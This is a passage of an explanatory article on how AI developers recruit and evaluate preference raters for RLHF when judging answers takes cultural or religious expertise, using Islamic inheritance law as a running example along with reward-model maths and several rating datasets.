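# Who Rates AI Outputs When Judging Them Takes Rare Cultural Expertise

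## What do raters contribute to training, and when are the right ones scarce?

Developers first train a large language model on a vast collection of existing writing, which teaches it to write by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. The model can then continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions well, so developers train it further. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two answers to the same question and record which is better, and the model learns to write answers of the kind they preferred. These people are called raters, though some companies call them annotators or labelers.

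Many answers can be judged without special knowledge, as when a recipe leaves out the cooking time and most adults can see it. But people also ask language models about burial customs, dialect words and points of religious law, and judging those answers well can take years of study. General raters, whom developers hire without testing their knowledge of the subject, will still pick one answer over the other when the task requires it. A cultural expert is someone with tested or recognised knowledge of a community's practices, language, law or arts. Membership of the community is not enough by itself.

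### From a choice to a training signal

A model writes two or more answers to a prompt, the text a user types. A rater reads them side by side and marks a preference, following the developer's instructions. In *Lecture 8* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert describes how much the design of the form matters. Anthropic's researchers used an eight-point scale with no midpoint for early Claude models, so every rater had to lean one way. Other forms allow a tie. Whatever the scale, nearly all developers then reduce the judgment to two labels, "chosen" and "rejected". These labels don't show whether the rater knew which answer was right or had no idea and picked one because the form required it.

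These records are the preference data. Each holds a prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y^+$ and the rejected answer $y^-$. Developers use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The reward model then scores answers in place of the raters, since no workforce could read every answer a model produces during training.

The usual link between the raters' choices and the reward model's numbers is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

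$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the two scores counts. With no gap, the formula gives each answer an even chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95 per cent. Training runs the formula backwards: it starts from the choices and looks for the scores that make those choices most probable. In practice this means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over all the recorded pairs, a quantity that is large whenever the reward model puts the rejected answer on top.

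In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the standard version also penalizes the language model for drifting too far from its starting point. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the chosen and rejected answers, but this method depends on the same formula and the same raters.

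### A grandfather and two brothers

Suppose a user asks how Islamic law divides the estate of a man who leaves a paternal grandfather, two full brothers and no other heirs. The model generates two answers. Answer A is fluent and well organised. It says that the grandfather takes the place of the dead father, that a father excludes brothers from inheriting, and that the grandfather therefore inherits everything. Answer B is shorter and rather clumsy. It says that the schools of law disagree, that under several of them the brothers share with the grandfather, and that the family should find out which school or statute applies to them.

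Answer A states a real rule, but only one school follows it. Sunni Islam has four main schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and regards all four as valid. Imam and Shittu (2026), in *Revisiting the Complex Competition Between Grandfather and Collaterals in Islamic Law*, trace the disagreement to the first generation of Muslims, since neither the Quran nor any ruling of the Prophet settled the case. Abu Hanifa held that the grandfather excludes the brothers because the law treats a grandfather as a father in many other respects. The Maliki and Shafi'i schools and the best-known Hanbali view let the brothers inherit alongside him. Their jurists reply that a grandfather does not affect other heirs' shares in every way a father does, and that he and the brothers are all related to the dead man through the dead man's father. Two of Abu Hanifa's leading students also held that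 the brothers inherit.

Under the majority rule the grandfather takes whichever is larger, a third of the estate or the share he would get if he counted as one more brother. (When heirs with fixed shares survive too, such as a widow or a daughter, he has three options to compare.) National statute can change the result again. Egypt's inheritance law of 1943, in Alzayat's *Egypt Inheritance Law*, an English translation by a law firm, has the grandfather share as a brother and guarantees him a sixth, with no option of a third. The rules give these divisions:

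| Heirs | Hanafi rule | Maliki, Shafi'i and main Hanbali rule | Egyptian statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather, one brother | Grandfather takes all | Half each | Half each |
| Grandfather, two brothers | Grandfather takes all | A third each | A third each |
| Grandfather, three brothers | Grandfather takes all | Grandfather a third, each brother two-ninths | A quarter each |

Shia law has its own inheritance system. *Islamic Laws*, a manual of rulings from the office of the Shia authority Ali al-Sistani, puts grandparents and siblings in the same class of heirs, and so does Article 862 of the Iranian civil code in Iran Data Portal's *Inheritance Law*.

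The relevant knowledge can be so narrow that someone who knows classical Hanafi law thoroughly could still misadvise a family in Cairo. Imam and Shittu list Egypt among the countries known for Hanafi law, and they also write that states following the Hanafi school exclude the brothers in all circumstances. A reader who combined the two statements would wrongly conclude that Egypt always excludes them. *Methodology of Egyptian Inheritance Law Reform* (Khitam, Hayati and colleagues, 2025) explains that Egypt did follow the Hanafi school before 1943. The drafters of the new law kept most of the school's rules but chose freely among the schools where they thought another view suited the country better.

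So Answer B is better, but a rater needs to know about the disagreement to see that. The fault in Answer A is an omission, so a general rater can't spot it just by reading the answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the general problem, that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, among the weaknesses of preference data. Some Muslim raters might also prefer Answer A if it matches what they learned at home.

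Language models produce answers with faults of this kind. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 800 questions, each with four correct options, one for each Sunni school. The questions did not name a school. GPT-5.1 picked the Hanbali ruling 35.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for an even spread, while Gemini 3 Flash spread its choices almost evenly. Most leanings were modest, and after correction for running 26 tests, only Claude Opus 4.5 differed significantly from an even spread. Because the format forced each model to choose one option, the experiment did not measure how often a model would have volunteered that the schools differ.

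An answer with a correct conclusion can be just as hard to judge. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports a manual check of 40 correct inheritance answers. A rater who checked only the final fractions would have passed all 40, but some relied on irrelevant or invented Quranic verses and sayings of the Prophet, and 27.5 per cent of the justifications from one Arabic model, ALLaM, contained basic errors in understanding the case or applying the rules.

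### What the formula assumes about raters

The Bradley-Terry formula uses one scoring function $r$ for all raters, which assumes that they weigh answers in the same way and differ only by chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. When they do, the reward model is fitted to the average, over all raters, of the probability that each prefers one answer to the other. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls this average the pooled win probability. *PEBS* (2026) adds that the resulting average rater may not match any real person.

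Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten raters compare the two answers to the grandfather question. Nine know nothing of inheritance law and choose the fluent Answer A 70 per cent of the time. The tenth is an expert and always chooses Answer B. The pooled probability for Answer A is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent, so the formula gives Answer A a score about 0.53 higher than Answer B's. Training then pushes the language model towards answers like A. A thousand more general raters would not help, because they would only measure the 70 per cent more precisely. Answer B scores higher only when experts make more than two-sevenths of the comparisons.

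Ordinary carelessness is a milder problem than a steady preference for polish over accuracy, because it narrows the gap between two answers' scores without reversing their order, which a steady preference can do. Researchers often model carelessness by multiplying the score gap by a number for each rater, which is high if the rater's choices track the scores closely and near zero if they are almost random. One number per rater is too crude, since the same person may be an excellent judge of recipes and a poor judge of inheritance shares. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes newer models that let the number vary with the type of question or with facts about the rater.

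Developers who collect only choices between pairs of answers may be unable to find the expert minority afterwards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that such choices do not contain enough information to recover the different types of rater behind them. That takes rankings of three or more answers. The formula also rules out circular preferences, which can arise naturally when a rater prefers one answer for its style, another for its accuracy and a third for its brevity.

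Lambert states the reasonable idea behind the method, which is that judging is far easier than writing. People can often tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either. The grandfather question does not fit this pattern well, because anyone who can see what Answer A is missing knows enough to have written most of Answer B.

### Other ways to grade the same answers

Developers can also give the comparison to an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade or compare answers. An LLM judge is cheap and always available, but its judgments may not reflect any more knowledge of a given community than a general rater's would.

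A rubric breaks the judgment into a written list of weighted criteria. A rubric for the grandfather question might give points for stating that the schools differ, attributing each rule correctly and getting the fractions right. Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues (2026) built a similar scoring scheme for *MAWARITH*, a collection of 12,500 Arabic inheritance cases, because they found that LLM judges were sensitive to prompt wording and their scores were hard to reproduce. The scheme gives 30 per cent of the marks each for identifying the heirs, the initial shares and the final division, and 10 per cent for recognising whether the shares need a proportional adjustment. A program can then mark each step by comparing it with a reference solution.

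This means expertise is needed earlier, to write the reference solutions. Bouchekif and colleagues state that they follow the majority opinion throughout. In one of their worked cases, the heirs are a grandfather, two full brothers, five full sisters and four great-granddaughters. The great-granddaughters get two-thirds, the grandfather gets a sixth, and the brothers and sisters share the last sixth. Under the Hanafi rule, the brothers and sisters would get nothing and the grandfather would get a third. The worked solution does not mention this, and the scoring would mark a correct Hanafi answer as an error. Abdelaal and colleagues object to this kind of marking in general, arguing that a model that answers according to another valid school has not made a mistake.

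Finally, developers often check their raters by measuring how much they agree. Raw agreement is misleading because two people choosing at random between two options will agree half the time. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. The best known is kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which chance alone would make them agree. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

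Raters can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Suppose two general raters each pick the more fluent answer 90 per cent of the time, and the form labels the answers "left" and "right" in random order. The raters agree on 82 per cent of the pairs. Chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement, so kappa is 0.64, which looks solid even though both raters may know nothing about the subject. If an expert joined them and kept choosing the clumsy but correct answer, average agreement would fall and the expert might look like the unreliable rater.

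### Three kinds of scarcity

*The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) surveys a decade of work on languages with little digital text. The "annotation scarcity paradox" is the friction that arises when the technical capacity to build language models outpaces the supply of people able to evaluate them. Marivate argues that the problem has grown worse since about 2023. Earlier systems did narrow tasks that a program could score at least roughly, but judging a free-form answer for accuracy and cultural fit takes someone who knows the language and culture deeply.

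Marivate's survey reports that of 2,144 African languages, at least 150 have a speech recognition system, 64 appear in a major benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), and 20 are supported by a regional language model. These counts are separate, so the 20 languages need not all be among the 64. Marivate finds similar gaps elsewhere. For example, one large Southeast Asian project covers 36 of about 1,300 indigenous languages. The survey is a narrative review of selected works. Marivate has long taken part in African language research and acknowledges that the survey covers Africa more fully than other regions.

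These figures count languages, so they provide little information about raters. A language missing from every benchmark may have thousands of learned speakers whom no researcher has approached. There may also be too few people to judge a particular subject in a language with many benchmarks. Abdelaal and colleagues cite a count of more than 40 benchmarks for Arabic, yet to check their own 4,000 questions on Islamic law they relied on a single professor, who reviewed 213 of them. Bouchekif and colleagues had two experts for their 12,500 inheritance cases, and only one of them looked at each difficult case.

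Such small numbers could reflect a real lack of experts, a tight budget, or the difficulty of persuading busy scholars to help. "Scarcity" can mean at least these three things, and each calls for a different response.

In the first, few people know the subject. Inheritance law probably belongs here, at least for its harder cases. According to *Analytical Study of Some Cases of Inheritance Distribution*, a study from Ahmadu Bello University in Nigeria, many Muslims struggle to understand such cases, including those involving a grandfather, and family disputes result. Early authorities also found cases involving a grandfather daunting. Imam and Shittu quote a report that the caliph Umar said anyone in a hurry to reach Hell should rule between a grandfather and brothers. Recruiting harder does little until more people have trained, so in the meantime developers have to make better use of the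 hours existing experts can give.

In the second situation, the experts exist but do not work where developers look for raters. A judge in a Nigerian Islamic court may regularly decide inheritance cases without having heard of an online rating platform. Marivate sees a version of this problem even in large volunteer projects such as Aya, which drew on collaborators from more than 100 countries to build training data in 65 languages. Such projects risk including too many emigrants and people with good internet connections, and too few speakers who live in the country itself. A developer who looks only at sign-ups could easily conclude that there are no qualified raters, when they are working in courts, seminaries and universities.

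In the third, developers can reach the right people, but those people refuse or soon stop. Marivate describes researchers asking communities for intensive work without offering matching recognition, money or control over the resulting models. Volunteers tire and drop out of long projects. Some communities and their advocates now want "data sovereignty", meaning that speakers own their language data and decide how others may use it, and agreeing on such terms takes time and trust. The survey gives no refusal rates, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortage comes from people refusing or quitting. Better pay would presumably persuade some who decline, but others may object to the task itself. Ibn Mas'ud, a companion of the Prophet and a noted jurist, reportedly told people to ask him about anything except the grandfather and the brothers. A scholar who shares that caution might well refuse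 to choose the better of two short answers on the subject, whatever the fee.

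## What makes someone qualified to judge a culturally specific answer?

A person may be qualified to judge a culturally specific answer because they belong to the community, know the subject, or have standing, which means that the community recognises their right to decide the matter. Knowing the subject is different from having standing. For example, a scholar who declines to rank two short answers about inheritance may know the law well but doubt that anyone has the right to settle a family's case that way.

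People often have only some of the qualifications that knowledge of a tradition, membership in it and authority to rule within it provide. A professor of Islamic law who is not a Muslim may be able to report exactly what each school teaches, but few Muslims would go to that professor for a ruling. A lifelong believer may have no legal training and no right to rule on anyone else's case. Which qualification matters most depends on what the rater has to judge.

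### Four things a rater might judge

Suppose a user asks how to greet a senior colleague in a Japanese office. A greeting is polite if the people who receive it take it that way, so the most important qualification is being a member of that community. A foreign linguist could learn the bows and honorific verbs, and might explain them better than most Japanese speakers can, but would have to ask those speakers whether a particular greeting now sounds stiff, and no one has standing to overrule their answer. Position within the community also matters, because a student who has never worked in an office may not know what a 60-year-old manager expects.

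Judging an explanation of a proverb takes knowledge of how people use it. Most English speakers have heard that a rolling stone gathers no moss, but they disagree about whether it warns against never settling down or praises people who keep moving. A historian of the language can show that the warning is the older sense, but can't call the newer one a mistake, because speakers change a proverb's meaning by using it differently. A good rater would know both senses, and many native speakers know only one.

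A rater needs knowledge to judge a religious ruling, but knowledge may not be enough. Someone who has studied the texts can tell whether an answer reports a school's rule correctly. However, many religious communities allow only recognised scholars to decide which rule a particular person should follow. Belonging to the community helps least here, because a family's customs may differ from what its own school teaches.

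Experts can settle only some questions about a poem's quality. In a ghazal, a form common in Persian and Urdu poetry, the couplets usually end on the same refrain with a rhyme just before it. An expert will notice when a model breaks this pattern or misuses an allusion, while a fluent reader may miss both. But two experts can agree on every technical point and still disagree about whether the poem is good. Critics and prize juries have influence, but readers don't have to accept their verdict.

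### How projects check belonging

Several recent projects select raters mainly by whether they belong to the culture, probably because that is the easiest qualification to verify. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) filtered people on the recruitment platform Prolific by nationality, asked them which culture they knew best, and checked that the two matched. *VideoNorms* (2025), a collection of social norms in American and Chinese television shows, used stricter criteria: country of residence, main language, earliest language, and whether people identified with a single culture. Each rater then completed 20 training examples, and the researchers reviewed the answers.

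Such checks confirm that a rater is an insider of some kind, but not how much of the community the rater knows. In *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (2025), two students from each of six countries, born and raised there, judged whether a list of norms was representative of their country. Agreement was 0.9 or higher in every country. In some countries both students approved every norm, so chance agreement was 100 per cent and kappa was undefined. Two university students of similar age could easily agree with each other and be wrong about farmers or pensioners.

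Insiders also disagree with one another more than these figures suggest. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, wrote scenarios in which a local norm conflicts with someone's personal preference. In one, guests of an Indian host should wait for the host before eating, but one guest wants to start while the food is hot. People from five countries chose between following the norm and allowing the preference. They agreed with one another least when the scenario came from their own culture, which Borah and colleagues take as a sign of real diversity within cultures.

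That seems right, though outsiders may also agree with each other because they share the same simple picture of a foreign country. Either way, a developer who treats agreement as a sign of reliability might choose people who have never eaten in an Indian home to judge answers about Indian table manners.

### What developers want the ratings for

Who should rate an answer also depends on the role the ratings are meant to play. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes the roles of extension, evidence and authority. A rater who provides evidence can testify either to a fact or to what a community thinks.

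| Model | What a rater's judgment is | Whom to recruit | How to treat dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | A guess at what the developers would choose | People who reproduce the developers' choices | As error: overrule it and drop raters who dissent often |
| Evidence about facts | Testimony about what is true | People who know the subject | As a sign that someone is mistaken: look for the likeliest answer |
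| Evidence about a community's views | A sample of opinion, or an informed report on it | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | As part of the finding: record the proportions |
| Authority | A decision that gives developers a reason to comply | A random and representative group | As legitimate: settle it by a fair procedure, such as a vote |

Coyne's main historical case of extension is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and screened applicants partly by how often the applicants agreed with them, using a flexible cutoff of 75 per cent.

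Screening raters by how often they agree with the researchers is a sensible way to hire people who will apply a company's policy consistently. When the researchers don't know the subject, though, it can reject the best rater, because an expert's correct choice may count as a disagreement. One such question would do little harm, but a screening test full of them would favor raters who share the researchers' blind spots.

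Coyne allows an exception when developers themselves want answers to meet an outside standard, such as what jurists of a given school would accept. They should then choose raters who can apply that standard, and matching the developers' own guesses is no longer a useful test.

Anthropic's early work, also from 2022, is closer to the evidence model. Its researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, hoping for something like the wisdom of crowds. The usual mathematical support for that hope is Condorcet's jury theorem. If people judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. But if each is more likely wrong than right, adding people makes the majority less reliable. Nine general raters like those in the inheritance example, each with a 30 per cent chance of being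 right, would reach a correct majority only about 10 per cent of the time.

Coyne's example of authority is "jury learning", a method that lets a developer choose which groups of people decide whether an online comment is toxic, and in what proportions. The raters' choices count because of who the raters are, even if no one can show that the choices are correct. A lone rater doesn't have this authority, but a random, representative group might, like a small legislature, if the developers have agreed to be bound by its decisions.

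Belonging fits this scheme easily as a source of evidence about a community's views, and knowledge as a source of evidence about facts. Religious standing fits less well. Long study and recognition give a mufti, a scholar qualified to give rulings, an authority that a random sample of believers would lack. Coyne mentions consent as another possible source of authority, which seems closer to the mufti's case because believers choose whom to consult. Coyne also discusses how people may accept a jury's verdict both because it is likely to be correct and because the jury is the proper body to give it, and the mufti resembles a jury in this respect.

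A single answer can call for several of these models, so Coyne recommends splitting the judgment into parts and finding suitable raters for each. For an answer about religious law, scholars could check the stated rule, ordinary believers could judge whether the tone is respectful, and the developer could decide how long the answer should be. This costs more than a single comparison and leaves open how much each part should count when the ratings conflict.

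### The question on the form

Even well-chosen raters give different answers depending on whether they are asked what they prefer or what their community would find appropriate. For example, a Japanese office worker who finds formal greetings tiresome might prefer a casual one, but would choose the formal one as appropriate, knowing that a senior colleague expects it. Both answers are honest, but a reward model trained on a mixture of them learns neither personal preferences nor community norms properly.

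Many rating forms leave open whose standards raters should apply. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a conscientious rater could not tell whether to apply company policy, personal judgment or the community's standards. Some raters will apply each of these, which may partly explain why agreement is so often low. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* avoided the problem by telling raters to consider the culture they grew up in and choose the style most appropriate for it.

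The *Re3Culture* dataset was built to keep the two questions apart. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with at least 150 from each. They screened for cultural belonging using a combination of nationality, ethnicity, residence, language, family background and self-identified culture, and sought a spread of ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups.

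Participants chose questions they considered realistic and important in their culture. For each question, they ranked the relevant values, wrote an answer guided by that ranking, and listed responses to avoid. They did this twice. The first time, they reported what they believed their community broadly recognises or expects today, "even when you personally disagree", with instructions not to rely on stereotypes. The second time, they reported what they personally considered important or appropriate, with instructions not to substitute the mainstream position.

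Yao and colleagues then checked whether participants had kept the two perspectives separate. The opening questionnaires contained attention checks under both perspectives, which were items with an instruction to select a particular response. Reviewers also compared each participant's two sets of written answers. Participants passed if fewer than 60 per cent of the pairs were highly similar. A share between 60 and 80 per cent led to a review, and participants above 80 per cent failed and had to revise their answers.

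The similarity rule catches people who copy one answer into both boxes, but it also penalises people who sincerely agree with the community on most things, and there must be many of them. A participant sent back for too much similarity might invent differences to pass, which would exaggerate the gap between the two perspectives in the written answers.

On the value questionnaires, people's personal profiles were similar, but not identical, to the profiles they gave for their community. Yao and colleagues see weaknesses in both. Reports about the community can favour highly visible norms, repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in what people privately think. Personal answers are direct evidence of what members value, but adding them up does not reveal which values people regard as shared. A developer therefore has to decide which to ask for based on the system's purpose. They would ask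 what the community expects if the system gives advice on greeting a manager, and ask for personal views if it is meant to reflect what Singaporeans themselves want.

Asking raters only which answer they prefer also makes it unclear whether they are judging its values or its other qualities. Yao and colleagues examined PRISM, an earlier dataset in which people from many countries chose between chatbot answers and explained their choices. They looked only at conversations about values or controversial subjects, and used a language model to sort the explanations. Only 11.4 per cent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness and 29.5 per cent factual accuracy. People don't always state their reasons, so values may have influenced more choices than this. Still, someone choosing between two answers about family duty may be responding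 more to how well each is organised than to what it says about family duty.

### Islamic law, where several answers are valid

Religious law is a hard case for all of these distinctions, because knowledgeable people can disagree without any of them being wrong. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 38 legal texts written over about 1,200 years. The texts cover the four main Sunni schools of law, the Twelver and Zaydi schools of Shia Islam, and the small Zahiri school. One specialist, an associate professor of law, read the texts and extracted 271 questions with answers, which the team expanded into 718 test items.

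The test handles disagreement by tying questions to particular sources. The prompts can give a book, its author, the school and the page. In one item, the model must list the eight conditions that Abu Hanifa required for *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later. He actually required six. Llama 4 Maverick did not correct the number and listed eight. Someone who knows the text can mark that answer wrong without having the standing to decide whether Abu Hanifa's rule is the best one or whether the user should follow it.

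Experts can grade culturally specific answers fairly consistently. Two specialists in Islamic law independently graded 140 answers from the harder tasks and reached a kappa of 0.73. However, they were comparing the answers with reference solutions, so the kappa reflects how consistently they applied a marking scheme. They might have agreed far less on what to tell a user who asked them for advice. GPT-5, the best of the nine models tested, was fully correct on 68 per cent of items, though newer models may well do better.

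The professor who checked 213 questions for Abdelaal and colleagues approved 207, asked for small changes to three and rejected three, two of them for attributing a ruling to the wrong school. One well-trained person can catch that kind of error. But the questions on law all came from one encyclopedia of the four Sunni schools. They leave out Shia law, and Abdelaal and colleagues acknowledge that relying on this source limits coverage of minority opinions within each school.

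Many religious authorities object to machines giving rulings at all, however accurate the answers. Elmahjub and colleagues survey their positions:

- Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, a state body that issues religious rulings, warns that AI applications can't tell true content from false.
- Nahdlatul Ulama, a large Muslim organisation in Indonesia, prohibits chatbots from issuing fatwas, the rulings that muftis give, because they lack a mufti's wisdom and intuition.
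- Iranian clerical leaders say that robots can't replace senior clerics.
- The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists from many countries, holds that qualified scholars must vet what AI systems produce on religious matters.

The objections draw on older ideas about what a mufti must be. The fourteenth-century jurist Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya taught that the same principle can lead to different outcomes in different circumstances, so a mufti has to understand the case. In the eleventh century, Ibn Abd al-Barr required moral integrity as well as learning. Neither requirement is easy to meet through a rating form, where the scholar sees a few lines about a stranger and records only which answer was better.

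Other scholars accept AI as a research aid under supervision. Saudi Arabia has a "Fatwa Robot" that draws only on rulings scholars have already approved and connects the user to a live scholar for questions those rulings don't cover. Malaysian scholars recommend that a system either state which school it follows or present several views with their sources.

These positions still allow some rating. A scholar who rejects machine-made fatwas could mark whether an answer reports the Maliki rule accurately, or whether it should have sent the user to someone qualified, but might refuse to help a model give more persuasive personal rulings. Scholars' ratings of its training answers make a model more likely to be right, but they don't give it the authority to rule on a person's case, which remains with the scholars.

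For future work, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025) propose in *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* a panel of three to five Islamic scholars for each prompt, varied by school, region and specialism. The scholars would measure their consensus and adjudicate their disagreements. In the study itself, three systems wrote essays on 50 titles taken from Islamic blogs. Language models with search tools graded the essays, and one human reviewed the grading and changed nothing.

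The proposed panel of three to five scholars is better than a single reviewer, but three scholars can't represent even the four Sunni schools. Five could, with one place left for a Shia jurist. The workload is also considerable, since even this small pilot of 150 essays would have required 450 to 750 readings.

Adjudication is the more doubtful part. More discussion may settle a disagreement about what a text says, but when scholars disagree because their schools do, a vote would mark the minority's valid answer as wrong. On the grandfather's inheritance, for example, a lone Hanafi would be outvoted three to one by colleagues from the other Sunni schools. Mushtaq and colleagues don't say how adjudication would treat such cases. Instead of voting, a panel could record which schools accept an answer and label it wrong only if none does.

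### Who speaks for a community?

A panel of scholars may represent every school and still leave out most of the community. Many religious and customary bodies have kept women out of senior offices, and their leaders have often dismissed small sects and reformers. A developer who relies on recognised authorities may then teach a model to present an established group's view as everyone's. Mushtaq and colleagues propose a mix of school, region and specialism, which would still allow an all-male panel.

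Ignoring the people an answer affects can be unfair to them, and it can also mean missing what they know. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular social position can often see things that others miss, including how a decision will harm them. A jurist may know every detail of a rule on divorce and still overlook what happens to a woman who follows the model's advice about it. If her testimony counts for less because of who she is, she also suffers what philosophers call epistemic injustice.

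Ordinary quality checks can exclude dissent even without any religious authority. In *Re3Culture*, reviewers sent back statements about the community's norms that they thought reflected "only a very small minority viewpoint". They accepted unusual views held by an identifiable group, and they did not apply the rule to personal answers, where dissenters could still record their views. A developer who trained only on the community answers would leave those personal views out.

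One reply is to consult authorities only on questions within their expertise. Scholars can say what a school teaches, but their standing doesn't make them experts on how believers live or whom a piece of advice might hurt. This follows Coyne's recommendation to split up the judgment. This approach works well when an answer can report both the official rule and the disagreement about it, but less well when a model has to recommend a single course of action.

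Another option is to recruit more widely within the community. Yao and colleagues found that restricting their sample to one demographic group shifted their estimates of a culture's values. On one questionnaire, the typical gap between groups within a culture was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. Recruiting from a single group can therefore distort the estimates almost as much as recruiting from the wrong country. Proportional sampling still leaves a small minority with very few raters. When the aim is to discover harms, Coyne argues for putting diversity ahead of proportion, so that a small group has enough raters to be heard.

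A third reply sets limits on what any community's authorities can decide. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates norms that bind everyone, such as the ban on torture, from norms that bind only members of a culture, such as not standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. The universal norms came from human-rights documents, medical ethics and similar sources, and researchers with lived experience of each country reviewed the local ones. On this approach, a council of elders could rule on table manners but could not remove a woman's protection from violence.

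The approach is most convincing for norms that hardly anyone disputes. Liang and colleagues kept a norm only if at least two of three reviewers confirmed its label, and 3,323 of 4,345 candidates passed. A procedure like this is likely to drop norms that one side sees as a local custom and the other as a basic right, and disputes about who speaks for a community often concern those norms. Some community members will also regard the human-rights documents as an outside authority.

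Defenders of recognised authorities can add that a developer who bypasses them is still not neutral, because someone has to choose the dissenters. An American company that picks reformers whose views it likes has made itself the judge of who represents Islam, and so has one that picks scholars on the same basis. Coyne warns of developers who advertise their raters' independence while keeping most of the control, so that responsibility for bad answers seems to pass to the raters. Publishing who the raters were, who selected them and what question they answered would give community members who feel misrepresented something specific to challenge, though it would not settle who speaks for the community.

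## How much do raters' backgrounds change their ratings?

Publishing who the raters were matters only if raters with other backgrounds would have given different ratings. Researchers building several large datasets expected that they would, so they set quotas for how many raters to recruit from each country, age group or gender. The evidence on how much background changes ratings is mixed, partly because some researchers compare group averages while others try to predict one person's ratings.

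### Raters can only choose among the answers they see

Community Alignment, built by researchers at Meta, is the largest openly available collection of multilingual preference data. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, and went through training and attention tests. For each prompt, they chose the answer they preferred out of four. At least ten people rated the same four answers for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can see where people disagreed about identical material. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country.

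Zhang and colleagues also ran a survey to test whether ordinary preference data could reveal such disagreements. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples from the same five countries, 15,000 people in total. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests, such as travel recommendations and help with writing. For most prompts, the researchers prepared answers that differed along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security, to "self-expression", meaning individual autonomy. Each of these prompts came with one answer at each end of the dimension, a balanced answer, and a language model's default answer.

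In every country, people's choices centred on the balanced answers, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers were secular and favoured self-expression. Only 41 per cent of people had preferences in the region the models covered. That figure is fairly generous, because the region starts at the lowest score any model reached on each dimension.

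However carefully a developer chooses raters, their ratings can miss a disagreement if the candidate responses are too similar. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One rater would like an answer that draws on the user's faith, and another would like a secular one. If all four candidates are secular, the religious rater has to pick one of them, and the resulting record looks just like the secular rater's.

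Most developers produce candidate answers by drawing several independently from one or more models. When Zhang and colleagues did this, only 15 per cent of sets of four contained a traditional answer, averaged across models, and 30 per cent contained a survival-oriented one. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably raise these figures. Asking one model to write all four answers together and make them represent diverse values raised them to 60 and 53 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a second of the same kind less likely.

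The researchers then tested how much a model could learn from each kind of candidate set. They used an LLM judge to simulate a rater who consistently held one value, and trained models on its choices. When the candidates were drawn independently, even from 21 different models, the trained models expressed the value barely more than before. When the candidates were written together, the trained models beat their untrained versions in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. The same judge made the choices and scored the results, so the experiment measures how much a model could learn from a perfectly consistent rater, which is presumably more than it would learn from real raters.

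A study may therefore find little difference between groups because the answers it showed them were too similar. The problem affects experts too. If all four answers to the grandfather question give him the whole estate, a Maliki scholar has no way to record an objection. Asking for answers with diverse values might not fix this, since all four could still make the same legal mistake.

### Evidence that groups differ

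The PRISM dataset, whose participants mostly cited helpfulness to explain their choices, did much to frame this question. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. Participants started conversations on subjects they chose, often values or controversies. Up to four of 21 models replied, and participants scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

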